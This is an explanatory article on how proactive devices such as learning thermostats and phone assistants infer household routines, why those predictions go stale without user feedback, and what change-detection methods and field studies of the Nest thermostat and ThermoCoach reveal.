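# Acting on predicted routines: what happens when the habit no longer matches what the user wants

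## What does it mean for a system to act on a routine, and what is a silent break?

Many everyday products record what a person does and use that record to predict what the person will want next. A learning thermostat warms the house before the household usually wakes. A car's navigation screen offers the route to work on a weekday morning, a video service fills its home page with more of what someone watched last month, and a digital assistant may switch off a lamp that the household usually switches off at eleven. Researchers in human-computer interaction call such systems *proactive*, meaning that they anticipate needs and act without an explicit instruction. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that people apply the word to simple reminders and recommendations as well as to systems that predict a user's goals and act on them.

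A *routine* is a pattern in what a person does, such as leaving for work at eight on weekdays. *Intent* is what the person wants on this occasion. The two usually match, which is why these products work, but a sensor can record only the routine. *Habit-based inference* means concluding what someone wants now from what they usually did before. An *override* is a user's correction of something the system did by itself, such as turning the dial back or cancelling the order.

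An override is often the only evidence a system gets that its prediction was wrong, and users don't always make one. A *silent break* happens when a routine stops matching what the user wants and the system receives no signal of the change. Suppose a woman who has left home at eight for years starts working from home on Thursdays. Her thermostat, which gets information about her only from its dial, still lets the house cool at eight. Turning up the heat would give the thermostat an override to learn from, but if she puts on a jumper instead, it has no data to distinguish that day from earlier Thursdays.

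### Four degrees of initiative

The consequences of a wrong guess depend partly on what the system does with it. Dawes (2020) lists the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank set out in 1978. At the lowest level, a human does the whole task. Higher levels include, in ascending order, ones where the computer suggests an option, acts if the human approves, acts unless the human stops it in time, and acts and informs the human afterwards. Four degrees of automation are enough for household products. In an invented example, somebody in a family showers at 6:45 a.m. on weekdays and has switched on the bathroom heater at 6:30 for months.

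| Degree of initiative | What the system does | The bathroom heater at 6:30 | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Mentions an option and leaves the doing to the user | The phone shows a shortcut to the heater's controls | The heater stays off |
| Asking for confirmation | Picks an action and waits for a yes | The phone shows "Turn on the bathroom heater?" | The heater stays off |
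| Acting with notice | Acts, and informs the user just before or after | The heater comes on and the phone shows a message with an "off" button | The heater runs |
| Acting unseen | Acts and sends nothing | The heater comes on; only the app's history has an entry | The heater runs |

The last column matters most for silent breaks. When the system suggests or asks, an outdated guess does little harm, because the heater stays off if the person ignores the phone. When the system acts, the heater runs until somebody notices and objects. A system with a guess has three basic choices: act on it, ask the user (a suggestion is a weak way of asking), or wait.

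Current research designs fall in different rows of this table. The assistant in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulation for testing phone assistants, works by confirmation. While observing, it can read information but not change anything, and it ends each turn by either waiting or sending the user a proposal. If the user accepts, a second component with access to all the apps in the scenario carries out the task alone and reports when it has finished. If the user declines, the assistant goes back to observing. *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a test built on video from the user's point of view, includes a mode closer to acting with notice. When a cook turns on a tap and an oven, the assistant is supposed to start tracking each of them in the background, stop when the cook turns them off, and report that it has done so.

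Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a simple timer that runs a heater all winter has high autonomy.

### Why behaviour is imperfect evidence of intent

Even if a system recorded everything a person did without error, it would not have a record of what the person wanted, because people do many things they did not intend to do.

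Psychologists use the word *habit* for a mechanism in the person. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a process in which a setting activates an association learned through repetition, and the association triggers an impulse to act. For example, coming home from work triggers the impulse to open a beer. A routine, as the term is used here, is only the pattern of behavior visible from outside. The person may be acting out of habit or making a new decision each time, and a motion sensor registers both in the same way.

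In *How habitual is everyday life?* (*Psychology & Health*), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of daily life runs on habit and how much of that people intend. They used ecological momentary assessment, questioning people repeatedly during ordinary life instead of asking them to remember it later. They messaged 105 adults in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported what they were doing, how far they had started it without conscious thought, how far they were doing it automatically, and how much they had wanted to do it (Rebar, 2025, *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*). McLaurin and colleagues, whose sample matches this one in size, countries and age range, give more detail. The messages arrived at random moments within six two-hour windows that each participant had chosen, replies counted only if they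 came within half an hour, and the week produced 3,755 completed surveys.

Participants had started 65% of their actions out of habit. They were carrying out 88% at least partly on autopilot, and 76% agreed with their intentions. The overlap between habit and intention matters for a system that learns from behaviour. *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), a University of Surrey press release, reports that 46% of all actions were both triggered by habit and intended. People therefore intended about 71% of the actions that habit started (46 divided by 65). Rebar's own article gives 67% for the wider group of actions that habit either started or carried along. About 19% of all actions were started by habit but not particularly intended.

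So a device that treated every habit-started action as a wish would be wrong nearly three times in ten, if the figures carry over. They may not, because the participants rated themselves, and people may not report accurately what they do without thinking. McLaurin and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over self-reported habit, though they defend the questions. Most of the reported activities were also work, childcare, housework and screen time, which are quite different from adjusting a thermostat. And a low score for wanting to do something can reflect indifference rather than a wish for the opposite. The study is therefore better evidence that a gap between habits and wishes exists than of its size in any product. The gap can also change over time. McLaurin and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the variation in habit strength was within individuals, from moment to moment, so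 the same person can act deliberately at one time and automatically an hour later.

Sometimes a habit conflicts with a person's plan. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) describes driving home from his university, intending to stop at the fish store. The route to the store is almost the same as the route home, so he has to remember to turn off at the right place. If the plan is not active enough in his mind at that moment, he follows the familiar route and arrives home without the fish. This fits what Norman calls a *capture error*, in which a well-practised sequence takes over from a similar but less practised one. A car that logged the journey would record another ordinary trip home. If it had predicted "home" that afternoon, the prediction would have counted as correct even though the driver had wanted to stop at the store.

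Such slips are common. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 in a week, a little under one a day, though they could only record the ones they noticed. Old habits also get in the way of new plans. In *Habit slips*, Labrecque, Wood and colleagues (2016) asked 150 people about something they had recently bought and meant to use regularly but hardly used. In a quarter of cases, the buyer had slipped back into an old habit.

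Laboratory animals are well known to persist in habits that no longer serve any goal, but *What is habit* (Gardner, 2024) points out that this finding does not reliably replicate in people in real-world settings. In *Do habits always override intentions?*, a study of snacking, habitual snackers ate more snacks, and people who intended to avoid snacks ate fewer. Behaviour is therefore decent evidence of intent, though biased towards past intentions. *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes habits as forming slowly and barely shifting with current goals or occasional departures. When someone changes their mind, their behaviour may lag behind, and a system that needs several contrary days before it revises a prediction adds a second delay.

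### Four ways a prediction misses

The family with the bathroom heater can illustrate four quite different failures. From the system's side they look much more alike than they are.

An *exception* is a one-off departure from a routine that otherwise still holds. For example, a person who usually showers at a quarter to seven has flu and stays in bed, so the heater warms an empty bathroom. With a humidity sensor, the system could detect that no shower took place. Without one, it receives no sign of the exception, because the only person who might have switched the heater off is asleep. Even an override would be of limited use, since a single sick day should not change tomorrow's prediction. An exception can also go unrecorded because the person absent-mindedly follows the routine, as in Norman's fish errand.

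A lasting change, or *preference drift*, looks at first like a temporary one. If the same person takes a job with later hours and starts showering at nine, no sensor can distinguish this from flu on the first morning. Only repetition can reveal the difference, and only if the new behaviour is visible. It may not be, because people adapt to their machines. In research on assistants that learn smart-home routines, Chiang (2020) found that users tried to improve the predictions in four ways: configuring, demonstrating, simplifying and complying. Complying makes drift hard to detect. Somebody who keeps showering early because the room is already warm makes the prediction come true, so nobody can tell from the log whether they prefer that time or are adapting to the system.

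In the third case, the system learned the wrong pattern from the start. Suppose the family only ever wanted the heater on when it was freezing outside, and the system learned the routine from weekday mornings in January. "Weekdays at half past six" and "when it is freezing" fit every entry in the record equally well. The wrong rule keeps producing the right action until the weather warms up. Even in April, the bathroom is only somewhat warmer than necessary, which may not bother anyone enough to touch a switch. A system that looks for changes in the person's behaviour will miss the error because the behaviour hasn't changed.

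In the fourth kind of miss, the pattern belongs to someone else in the household. The early showers were the teenage son's, but the account is in his mother's name. The system can detect that a switch moved at half past six, but unless it can identify people, it can't tell who moved it. When the son goes on a school trip, the heater keeps running for his showers. Sharing a device can also leave the error uncorrected, because the mother assumes the heat is for her son and he assumes she set it.

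In all four cases, users may not override the system because they are satisfied, indifferent, out of the house, or think the fault is theirs. *Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015), a field study of software that managed household energy tariffs, offers some evidence of self-blame. Its findings suggest that users take responsibility for unwanted automated outcomes when they can flexibly adjust how much they delegate. That is probably a healthy attitude, but it might also mean that fewer complaints reach the system. A system that counts every uncorrected action as a success will become more confident in its wrong guesses.

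### The case for acting unasked

Many people would like a system that always asks before acting, at least at first. Zargham and colleagues report that users typically prefer low initiative to begin with and more as they become familiar with the system. Yang, Patel and colleagues note in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) that a highly autonomous robot can reduce its user's feeling of control. But people differ in how much initiative they want, as *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) points out, and a preference for always being asked before purchases over $50 implies that smaller ones can go through without asking.

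Asking also takes some of the mental effort that habits save. Benjamin Gardner, a co-author of the everyday-habits study, says in BBC Science Focus' *Your brain runs on autopilot most of the time* that if people had to think about everything they did, life would be "almost paralysing". A phone that asks about the heater every morning makes the user decide again on something already settled. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) similarly argues that a household robot fully relieves the user of the mental work of delegating only if it helps without anyone prompting it or stating a goal.

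Many routines do hold. *Changing circumstances disrupting habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) cites a diary study in which people did 47% of their daily activities almost every day and usually in the same place. Suppose the heater's prediction is right on 240 of 250 working days. Asking every morning would prevent ten half-hours of wasted heat, but the family would have to answer 250 questions. Most families would probably rather accept the wasted heat. Asking makes more sense before a purchase or before unlocking the front door, where one wrong action can be worse than a year of questions.

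## How does a system learn a habit, and how long does it go on believing one that has ended?

To switch on the bathroom heater at 6:30 unasked, a system has to turn log entries into a number, compare it with a threshold, and update it with each new morning's data. The update rule largely determines how long the system treats an outdated habit as current.

### From log entries to a prediction

Each log entry records an event (someone switched on the heater), the time, and usually some context, such as the room or the outdoor temperature. The system first groups entries that count as the same act, so switching on the heater at 6:28 and doing so at 6:34 are two instances of one routine. It then estimates how often the act happens in situations like the present one, such as weekday mornings, and acts if the estimate is above a threshold, say 0.5.

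Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability*, spell out these steps for a phone assistant that suggests recurring tasks. Each record holds a goal, an app, a scenario such as being at home or commuting, and a timestamp. A language model scores how similar any two goals are, and goals that score at least 0.94 (where 1 means identical) count as the same routine. A routine qualifies only if it has at least twelve occurrences, including at least four in the current scenario. Each occurrence in that scenario adds a weight based on how close it is to the current time of day. An occurrence at the same time adds 1, one an hour away adds 0.61, and one three hours away adds almost nothing. If the weights sum to at least 0.25, the assistant may suggest the task. If no routine qualifies, it makes no suggestion.

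The researchers tested the method at 315 moments from the phone records of 82 people. On average, 84% of its suggestions came at moments that called for one, against 68% for an assistant that always makes a suggestion. The method made suggestions at 37% of the moments that called for none, and this rose to 62% when the researchers removed the scenario condition.

But the formula has no term for the age of a record. It also counts only occurrences, so days when the user skips the routine don't count against it. Somebody who ordered coffee on twelve spring mornings and then gave it up would still get a coffee suggestion in autumn, unless another routine outranked it. An outdated suggestion is a small nuisance, but a heater that acted by itself under the same rule would continue an abandoned routine for as long as the old records stayed in memory. *PersonalAlign* (2026), an earlier method for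 phone assistants, leaves the last step to a language model. The model receives a summary of each routine's usual times, scenarios and frequency, and is told to suggest nothing unless one of the routines matches well. The summary doesn't include the date of the last occurrence either.

### Two update rules

An estimate can fall only if the system also counts the mornings when the routine did not happen. Suppose for now that it detects all of these correctly, and records 1 for a morning that fits the habit and 0 for one that doesn't.

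The simplest rule is plain counting:

estimate = (fitting mornings + 1) / (all mornings + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the Beta-Bernoulli model, which treats each morning as a toss of a biased coin. It starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every possible bias is equally likely before any data arrive. A new system's estimate therefore starts at 0.5, and after sixty mornings that fit the habit, it reaches 61/62, or about 0.98.

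Now the person takes the job with later hours. After n contrary mornings the estimate is 61/(62 + n), which equals 0.5 at n = 60, so it takes 61 contrary mornings for the estimate to fall below the threshold. Until then, the system heats an empty bathroom for about twelve working weeks. Contrary mornings must always outnumber fitting ones before the heating stops, so a family with a year of early showers behind it would wait another year. Plain counting gives a morning from last winter as much weight as yesterday morning, which is right only if the habit never changes.

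The usual alternative is exponential forgetting:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × today's value

Here λ, the forgetting factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, every contrary morning multiplies the estimate by 0.9. Starting from 1, the estimate falls to 0.53 after six contrary mornings and 0.48 after seven, so the heater stops in the second week of the new job. But a five-day holiday also produces contrary mornings and lowers the estimate to 0.59. It then takes fourteen normal mornings to bring the estimate back above 0.9. Two weeks away would lower it to 0.35, and the bathroom heater would be off when the family returned.

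| Rule | Contrary mornings needed to fall below 0.5 | Estimate after 5 days away | Estimate after 10 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting, after 60 fitting mornings | 61 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.99 | 69 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.95 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.9 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Fast forgetting also makes the estimate fluctuate when the habit hasn't changed. If someone steadily wants heat on 80% of mornings, an estimate with λ = 0.9 varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with about 0.025 for plain counting over 250 mornings.

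No choice of λ avoids the trade-off, because a new job and a holiday produce the same data for the first five days. A designer can only decide which mistake does less harm, or get information from elsewhere, such as a calendar.

Some systems instead use a fixed window, counting every day within it equally and ignoring anything older. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes a trial with one person's data in which an AI agent reviewed the preceding 30 days before adjusting bedtime reminders. If a habit had occurred on every day in such a window, it would take 16 days without it for the habit to fall below half. The agent also had to consider whether data were missing, so that a gap in the record did not automatically change a reminder. Many household devices are less careful to distinguish between an event that didn't happen and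 one that wasn't recorded.

### When silence counts as approval

In the example so far, the heater has detected every morning that went against the habit. A device without a suitable sensor can learn only from overrides. Suppose such a device switches the heater on, then records 0 if somebody switches it off and 1 if nobody does.

Let f be the share of mornings on which the person still wants the heat, and q the share of unwanted actions that they override. The device writes a 0 only when the action was unwanted and the person overrode it, which happens on q × (1 − f) of mornings. The estimate therefore settles near

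1 − q × (1 − f)

When the routine has ended completely, f is 0 and the estimate settles near 1 − q. That is 0.8 for a person who overrides one wrong action in five, and 0.95 for one who overrides one in twenty. The estimate now measures how often the user lets a wrong action stand. A device that acts when the estimate is above 0.5 will stop reliably only if the user overrides more than half of its mistakes.

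Forgetting doesn't help much here, since the recent records are mostly false approvals too. With λ = 0.9 the estimate fluctuates around 0.8, and five overrides in a row would lower it to 0.47. If overrides are independent, such a run starts on about one morning in 3,125. Overrides that aren't consecutive can also lower the estimate enough, so the heater might stop eventually, but the family can't rely on that. An estimate of 0.95 would need seven overrides in a row, at odds of more than a billion to one. Recommenders have the further problem of shaping the behaviour they learn from.

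Silence may be good evidence of approval when the user is looking at the result. *Bsmooth* (2016), a study of a search tool that resolves ambiguous terms, raised the worry that people who accept a default might just be lazy. It found that workers accepted a default about as often as they chose the same option when they had to answer explicitly. But those workers were looking at the result while doing a task, whereas the owner of a heater may be asleep or out.

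Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, shows how misread reactions can harm a learning system. A small language model shopped for simulated users by day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and in some conditions the judge was a second model that read the users' reactions. One version of this judge counted an attempt as a success when the user had politely given up, and three of its five runs collapsed after training on such attempts on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It classed silence and vague remarks as "null", and the shopping model learned nothing from them. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined because clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 they were no better than a model that judged its own work.

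The same study tested customers who could not see whether the agent had done their task. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the resulting lessons came from failures that customers had thanked the agent for. Users' reactions can't reveal a failure they don't know about. The mother who assumes the heater is running for her son is in the same position.

Suppose the heater used the "null" approach, in which only overrides change its estimate. With λ = 0.9, it would drop the routine after seven overrides. A person who never wants the heat and overrides it one time in five would get it to stop in about 35 mornings, instead of never. A person who overrides it one time in twenty would need about 140. But a family that wants the heat on 95% of mornings and cancels it on the other 5% would also override it one time in twenty, and would lose a routine it wants just as quickly. Both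 households would produce the same log, so no formula could distinguish them by the rate of overrides alone.

### Detecting a break

Forgetting old data at a fixed rate means forgetting it equally fast whether or not the habit has changed. A system could instead keep data for a long time and look for signs that it no longer applies. Machine learning researchers call the underlying problem *concept drift*. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, uses the term mainly for a change over time in the relation between the input data and the target. For the heater, the inputs include the hour and the temperature, and the target is whether the person wants heat.

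*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes *real drift*, in which the same inputs now go with a different target, from *virtual drift*, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Preference drift is real drift, as when a person no longer wants heat at 6:30 on a weekday. A cold winter is virtual drift if the family still wants the heater on freezing mornings, as it always has. Drift can also be recurrent. For example, a family may stop using the heater every April and start again every October. A system that discards the routine over the summer has to relearn it each autumn.

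All change detectors trade delay against false alarms. The classic one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for quality control. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, Walter Shewhart's earlier control charts looked only at the latest measurement, whereas Page's method adds up evidence over time:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + ln(p₁ / p₀))

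Here p₀ is the probability of today's observation if the habit still holds, and p₁ is its probability if the habit has ended. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Because S never falls below zero, sixty mornings that fit the habit do not offset later evidence that it has ended, whereas in plain counting they would.

Suppose 5% of mornings break the habit while it holds, and 80% do once it has ended. Each morning that breaks the habit then adds ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, to the score, and each morning that matches it subtracts 1.56. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, where h is the alarm threshold. Setting h to 5.52 is enough for an average of at least 250 mornings, or one working year, between false alarms, and two mornings in a row that break the habit will trigger the alarm.

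The calculation assumes that contrary mornings are independent, but people have flu for several days running. For the detector to ignore a five-day holiday, h must be above 13.9, and it then takes six contrary mornings to detect the new job. This is hardly faster than forgetting with λ = 0.9, although the estimate does not fall in the meantime. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that Gary Lorden and later George Moustakides proved CUSUM optimal for worst-case delay under a limit on false alarms. However, the proof requires the designer to know p₀ and p₁, and nobody knows them for a new household.

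*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the time since the last change, instead of choosing one. Each morning, every run either grows by one day or ends, with a prior chance of ending called the hazard rate. The algorithm then reweights the runs by how well each one predicted the day's observation, and averages across them to predict the next.

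After sixty mornings that fit the habit, the probability of a contrary morning is 1/62 if the old run continues and 1/2 if a new run has just begun, because a new run has no data. This example uses a hazard rate of 1/250, about one change per working year, and compares only two explanations: no change, or a change just before the first contrary morning. The probability of a change is then 11% after one contrary morning, 72% after two and 98% after three. If the family was only ill and resumes its showers on the fourth day, the old run becomes the more likely explanation again after about four normal mornings. A higher hazard rate would make the system quicker to notice a new job, but also quicker to mistake an illness for a lasting change.

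ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that nobody has to guess a time scale for change in advance. It tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than a threshold. The threshold shrinks as the parts get longer, so ADWIN can detect a large change from a few observations but needs many to detect a small one.

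None of these methods is best in every case. Khan and Sadaoui tested fifteen detectors and found that, among those using control charts, one did best on abrupt changes, while two others were more reliable across all the data. One of those two applies exponential forgetting to the error rate. But each of their artificial data streams contained 40,000 observations, with a change roughly every 10,000. At 250 working mornings a year, the bathroom heater would take 160 years to collect that many. A household detector has far less data to work with, and gradual changes are the hardest to detect with so little. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation took about 500 observations to detect.

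### When the evidence never arrives

All the detectors above eventually need information about whether a prediction was right, which machine-learning researchers call a *label*. For the heater, an override is a label, and so is a reading from a humidity sensor.

Lorden's work also gives a floor on how quickly any detector can react. For long intervals between false alarms, the average delay is at least roughly

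ln(average time between false alarms) / D

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one observation supplies on average that the change has happened. Real detectors can be well short of this floor. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied it to the moment when a language model starts making things up. The floor was 1.3 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the best detectors took 11 to 13, and that counts only the cases they caught, under a third of the total.

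With the heater's earlier figures and one false alarm per 250 mornings, the floor depends heavily on how much of the contrary evidence gets into the log:

| Share of contrary mornings that leave a record | Records per 100 mornings, before and after the break | D | Minimum average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5, then 80 | 1.91 | 3 mornings |
| One in five | 1, then 16 | 0.31 | 18 mornings |
| One in twenty | 0.25, then 4 | 0.07 | 74 mornings |
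| None | 0, then 0 | 0 | No limit |

The middle rows are fairly encouraging. A device that counts silence as approval can keep an estimate of 0.8 for years after a habit ends, but a detector that watches for a rise in overrides could in principle detect the change within a month, even if overrides are sparse. The detector would need a record of the household's usual override rate, and a rise might only mean that somebody had become less patient.

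In the last row, the log looks exactly the same before and after the break, so D is zero and no finite delay is long enough to detect the change. Recent work on quite different systems describes the same limit. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) states that drift can be detected without labels only if the inputs change too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports the same restriction for automated risk decisions. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while monitors that used no labels gave no reliable signal.

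Late labels are a milder problem. *What Changed?* (2026) measured their effect on a detector of real drift and found that holding labels back by 1,000 observations delayed detection by the same amount, from observation 1,300 to observation 2,300.

The woman who puts on a jumper on Thursdays gives the thermostat no label. A motion sensor might help by showing that somebody is now at home, but it couldn't show whether she wants the heating on. Without a sensor, every cold Thursday adds another approval to the log, and a better algorithm would still be working from the same false record. The thermostat needs evidence from outside its log, and the most direct way to get it is to ask her occasionally whether the old schedule still suits her.

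## What happened when thermostats learned household routines?

In October 2011 the American company Nest Labs began selling a thermostat that learned a household's schedule from how people turned its dial. It cost $249, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, call it the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning.

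*Evaluation of the 2013–2014 Programmable and Smart Thermostat Program* (Aarish, Perussi and colleagues, 2015) reports that many studies had found only about half of owners programmed their programmable thermostats, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency suspended its energy-saving label for these devices in 2009. A thermostat that set its own schedule would remove the need for owners to program it, provided the schedule was right.

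### How the Nest learned

Auto-Schedule, one of two features in the first Nest that acted on a household's behaviour, built a weekly timetable of temperatures from people's adjustments. The first version took about a week. Nest Labs did not publish the algorithm, but Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, a help page for the older models, outlines the rule. At first, every adjustment goes into the schedule. Later, an adjustment changes the schedule only if somebody makes a similar one on more than one day. The software then works out whether the pattern applies every day, on weekdays or on one day of the week. It uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once, and it does not change entries made by hand.

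If the motion sensor in the wall unit detected nobody for about two hours, Auto-Away treated the house as empty and switched the thermostat to an energy-saving temperature that the user had chosen. The sensor covered only the area around the thermostat, so it could not distinguish an empty house from one where someone was working in another room.

In 2014 Nest Labs redesigned how its thermostat learned schedules, partly because the original algorithm was slow to adapt to changes after the first few weeks. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes a user who had preferred 72°F (22°C) at nine in the morning and then began turning the dial down to 69°F. The old algorithm would have missed this lasting change, while the new one moved the nine o'clock setting. But the new algorithm also treated a lack of interaction as a sign of satisfaction.

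Nest Labs tested the redesign in a six-week trial. It told all participants that they were getting a new version, but gave half of them the old one. People with the new algorithm adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited their schedules 31% less often. When asked which version they preferred, 46% of them chose the new one, but so did 36% of the people who had received the old algorithm again. The redesign probably helped somewhat. But since more than a third of the placebo group saw an improvement in an unchanged algorithm, people may be poor judges of how well a thermostat follows their routine. Counting adjustments has a weakness too, because people who have given up correcting a thermostat also adjust it less.

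The current model, the fourth generation, uses a different system called Smart Schedule. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* explains that the system still learns from adjustments, but can also shift the timing of sleep temperatures and add energy-saving periods, using the motion sensor or the location of the owner's phone. The main difference is that owners can choose whether the thermostat needs their approval to change the schedule. On "Automatic", it changes the schedule and sends a notification. On "Suggestions", it sends each proposed change to the owner's phone and waits for an answer. "Off" stops the changes.

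Google also suggests that owners whose routine changes significantly might want to erase what the thermostat has learned. This would work, but the user has to notice that the schedule no longer fits and then find a reset button several menus down. Turning learning off instead would leave the old schedule in place and only stop the thermostat from updating it.

### Living with a learning thermostat

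Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households in eight American states between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. The participants were early enthusiasts, and most were affluent and comfortable with technology. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men. If these enthusiasts had trouble understanding the device, less interested owners would probably have had more.

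One participant, a software designer in California, was happy with his Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. His pregnant daughter had visited, and the family had turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The thermostat then treated the cooler setting as a daily preference.

The thermostat had treated an exception as a routine. Requiring several similar adjustments before the thermostat learns anything protects against a single odd evening, but a guest who stays for a week produces the repeated adjustments that trigger learning. The reason for the adjustment would have shown that it was an exception, but the dial recorded only a temperature and a time. Yang and Newman propose letting users flag such exceptions so that the system does not learn from them.

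Another participant had the opposite complaint, that the Nest didn't learn readily enough, and called it "arrogant". This person had set it to 75°F for the evening and wanted it to stay there that night, but it went back to a different temperature.

Auto-Away caused problems for one user when it was on, but so did turning it off. A software developer in Arizona, who lived alone, was working at home one afternoon when the house became uncomfortably warm. He found that the thermostat read about 80°F (27°C) because Auto-Away had treated the house as empty. He set it back to 73°F and turned the feature off. For the next six hours, he also walked past the thermostat once an hour to make sure that it registered him. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out, and he regretted turning Auto-Away off. He still left it off because he expected it to make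 the same mistake again.

In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed to start when everybody had left, wasting energy on an empty home. One family discovered that this had been going on for several days during the hottest week, with the air conditioner running heavily. This error is much harder to notice than the one in Arizona, because a person who is too hot indoors soon goes to the thermostat, but nobody is in an empty house to notice that it is too cool. A system that learned mainly from complaints would therefore receive far more about hot rooms than about cooled empty houses, and might gradually stop turning the cooling down at all. One participant suspected that this had happened to him, because he had pressed the button for "still at home" several times in the first weeks and later Auto-Away hardly ever came on. Months afterwards he decided, perhaps correctly, that the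 thermostat was in a bad place for detecting people.

Yang and Newman report that more than half of the participants nevertheless thought the Nest remembered their settings "well enough". They name nine people who felt this way and eight who thought the learning worked poorly, so the majority was narrow even among those who took a side. Many of the satisfied users kept regular hours or steady temperatures, so the learning worked best for people whose routines changed least.

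Some of the satisfaction also came from the controls. One woman had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt at home, even in summer, instead of turning up the temperature. With the Nest, she could change the temperature from her phone. Easier controls make users more likely to override a setting, which improves both their comfort and the evidence a learning system receives.

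Users also changed their own behaviour to suit the algorithm. One man played with the dial constantly in the first week and ended up with a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and limited himself to three adjustments a day. A father of two programmed his schedule by hand because he did not want the thermostat to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature unnecessarily high or low. These workarounds made sense, but they made the thermostat's record of what people wanted less accurate, since it left out any times when somebody was uncomfortable and decided not to touch the dial.

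### Proposing a schedule instead of applying one

Three years after the Nest appeared, Newman, Yang and other researchers tested a system that needed the household's approval before changing anything. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes the 12-week trial, held in Virginia in the summer of 2014. The system, ThermoCoach, used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to estimate how likely a home was to be occupied at each time of day. It then emailed the household three alternative schedules alongside the current one.

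The proposals added *setbacks*, periods when the thermostat lets the house get warmer in summer (or colder in winter) because people are out or asleep. The email gave predicted savings of 5%, 7% and 10%, each with a warning about comfort, from "barely change" to "will decrease". One button activated a schedule and another opened it for editing. If nobody pressed either, the thermostat went on as before.

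All the homes in the study received Nest thermostats and Nest's monthly energy report, and the researchers divided them into three groups. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, with the automation off. A second used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. The third also programmed by hand, but got the ThermoCoach email in August. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the manual group and 12.4% more than the automation group.

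Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a schedule based on a proposal. Across the whole study, 15 homes had kept their thermostats at one constant temperature before the email. All six of these in the ThermoCoach group added setbacks, and none of the other nine did. If the proposals had made no difference, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times. This is good evidence that the email changed people's schedules, even though the study was small.

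Some households refused ThermoCoach's suggestions for reasons its sensors had not detected. Five homes rejected every option, and four edited a schedule before activating it. One woman kept her house at 79°F during the day for her rabbits, but ThermoCoach proposed 87°F (31°C) because the people were out. Another rejected a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flashes. Others had fish tanks, or were already saving energy with settings so high that a further increase seemed absurd. Two people were too busy, and one of them did not remember getting the email. If the system had applied its best guess automatically, it would have been wrong in several of these homes, including the one with the rabbits.

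But an accepted proposal did not always continue to suit the household. A participant the researchers call Liz activated a schedule without realising that it included a setting of 83°F. Whenever she noticed the thermostat at 83°F she turned it down, but she never thought to check the schedule. She learned the cause only in the final interview, about two months after the email. ThermoCoach could not follow up on her overrides because the researchers managed to send only one round of proposals. Liz suggested a second email that would tell her she was constantly overriding the schedule and offer a new one.

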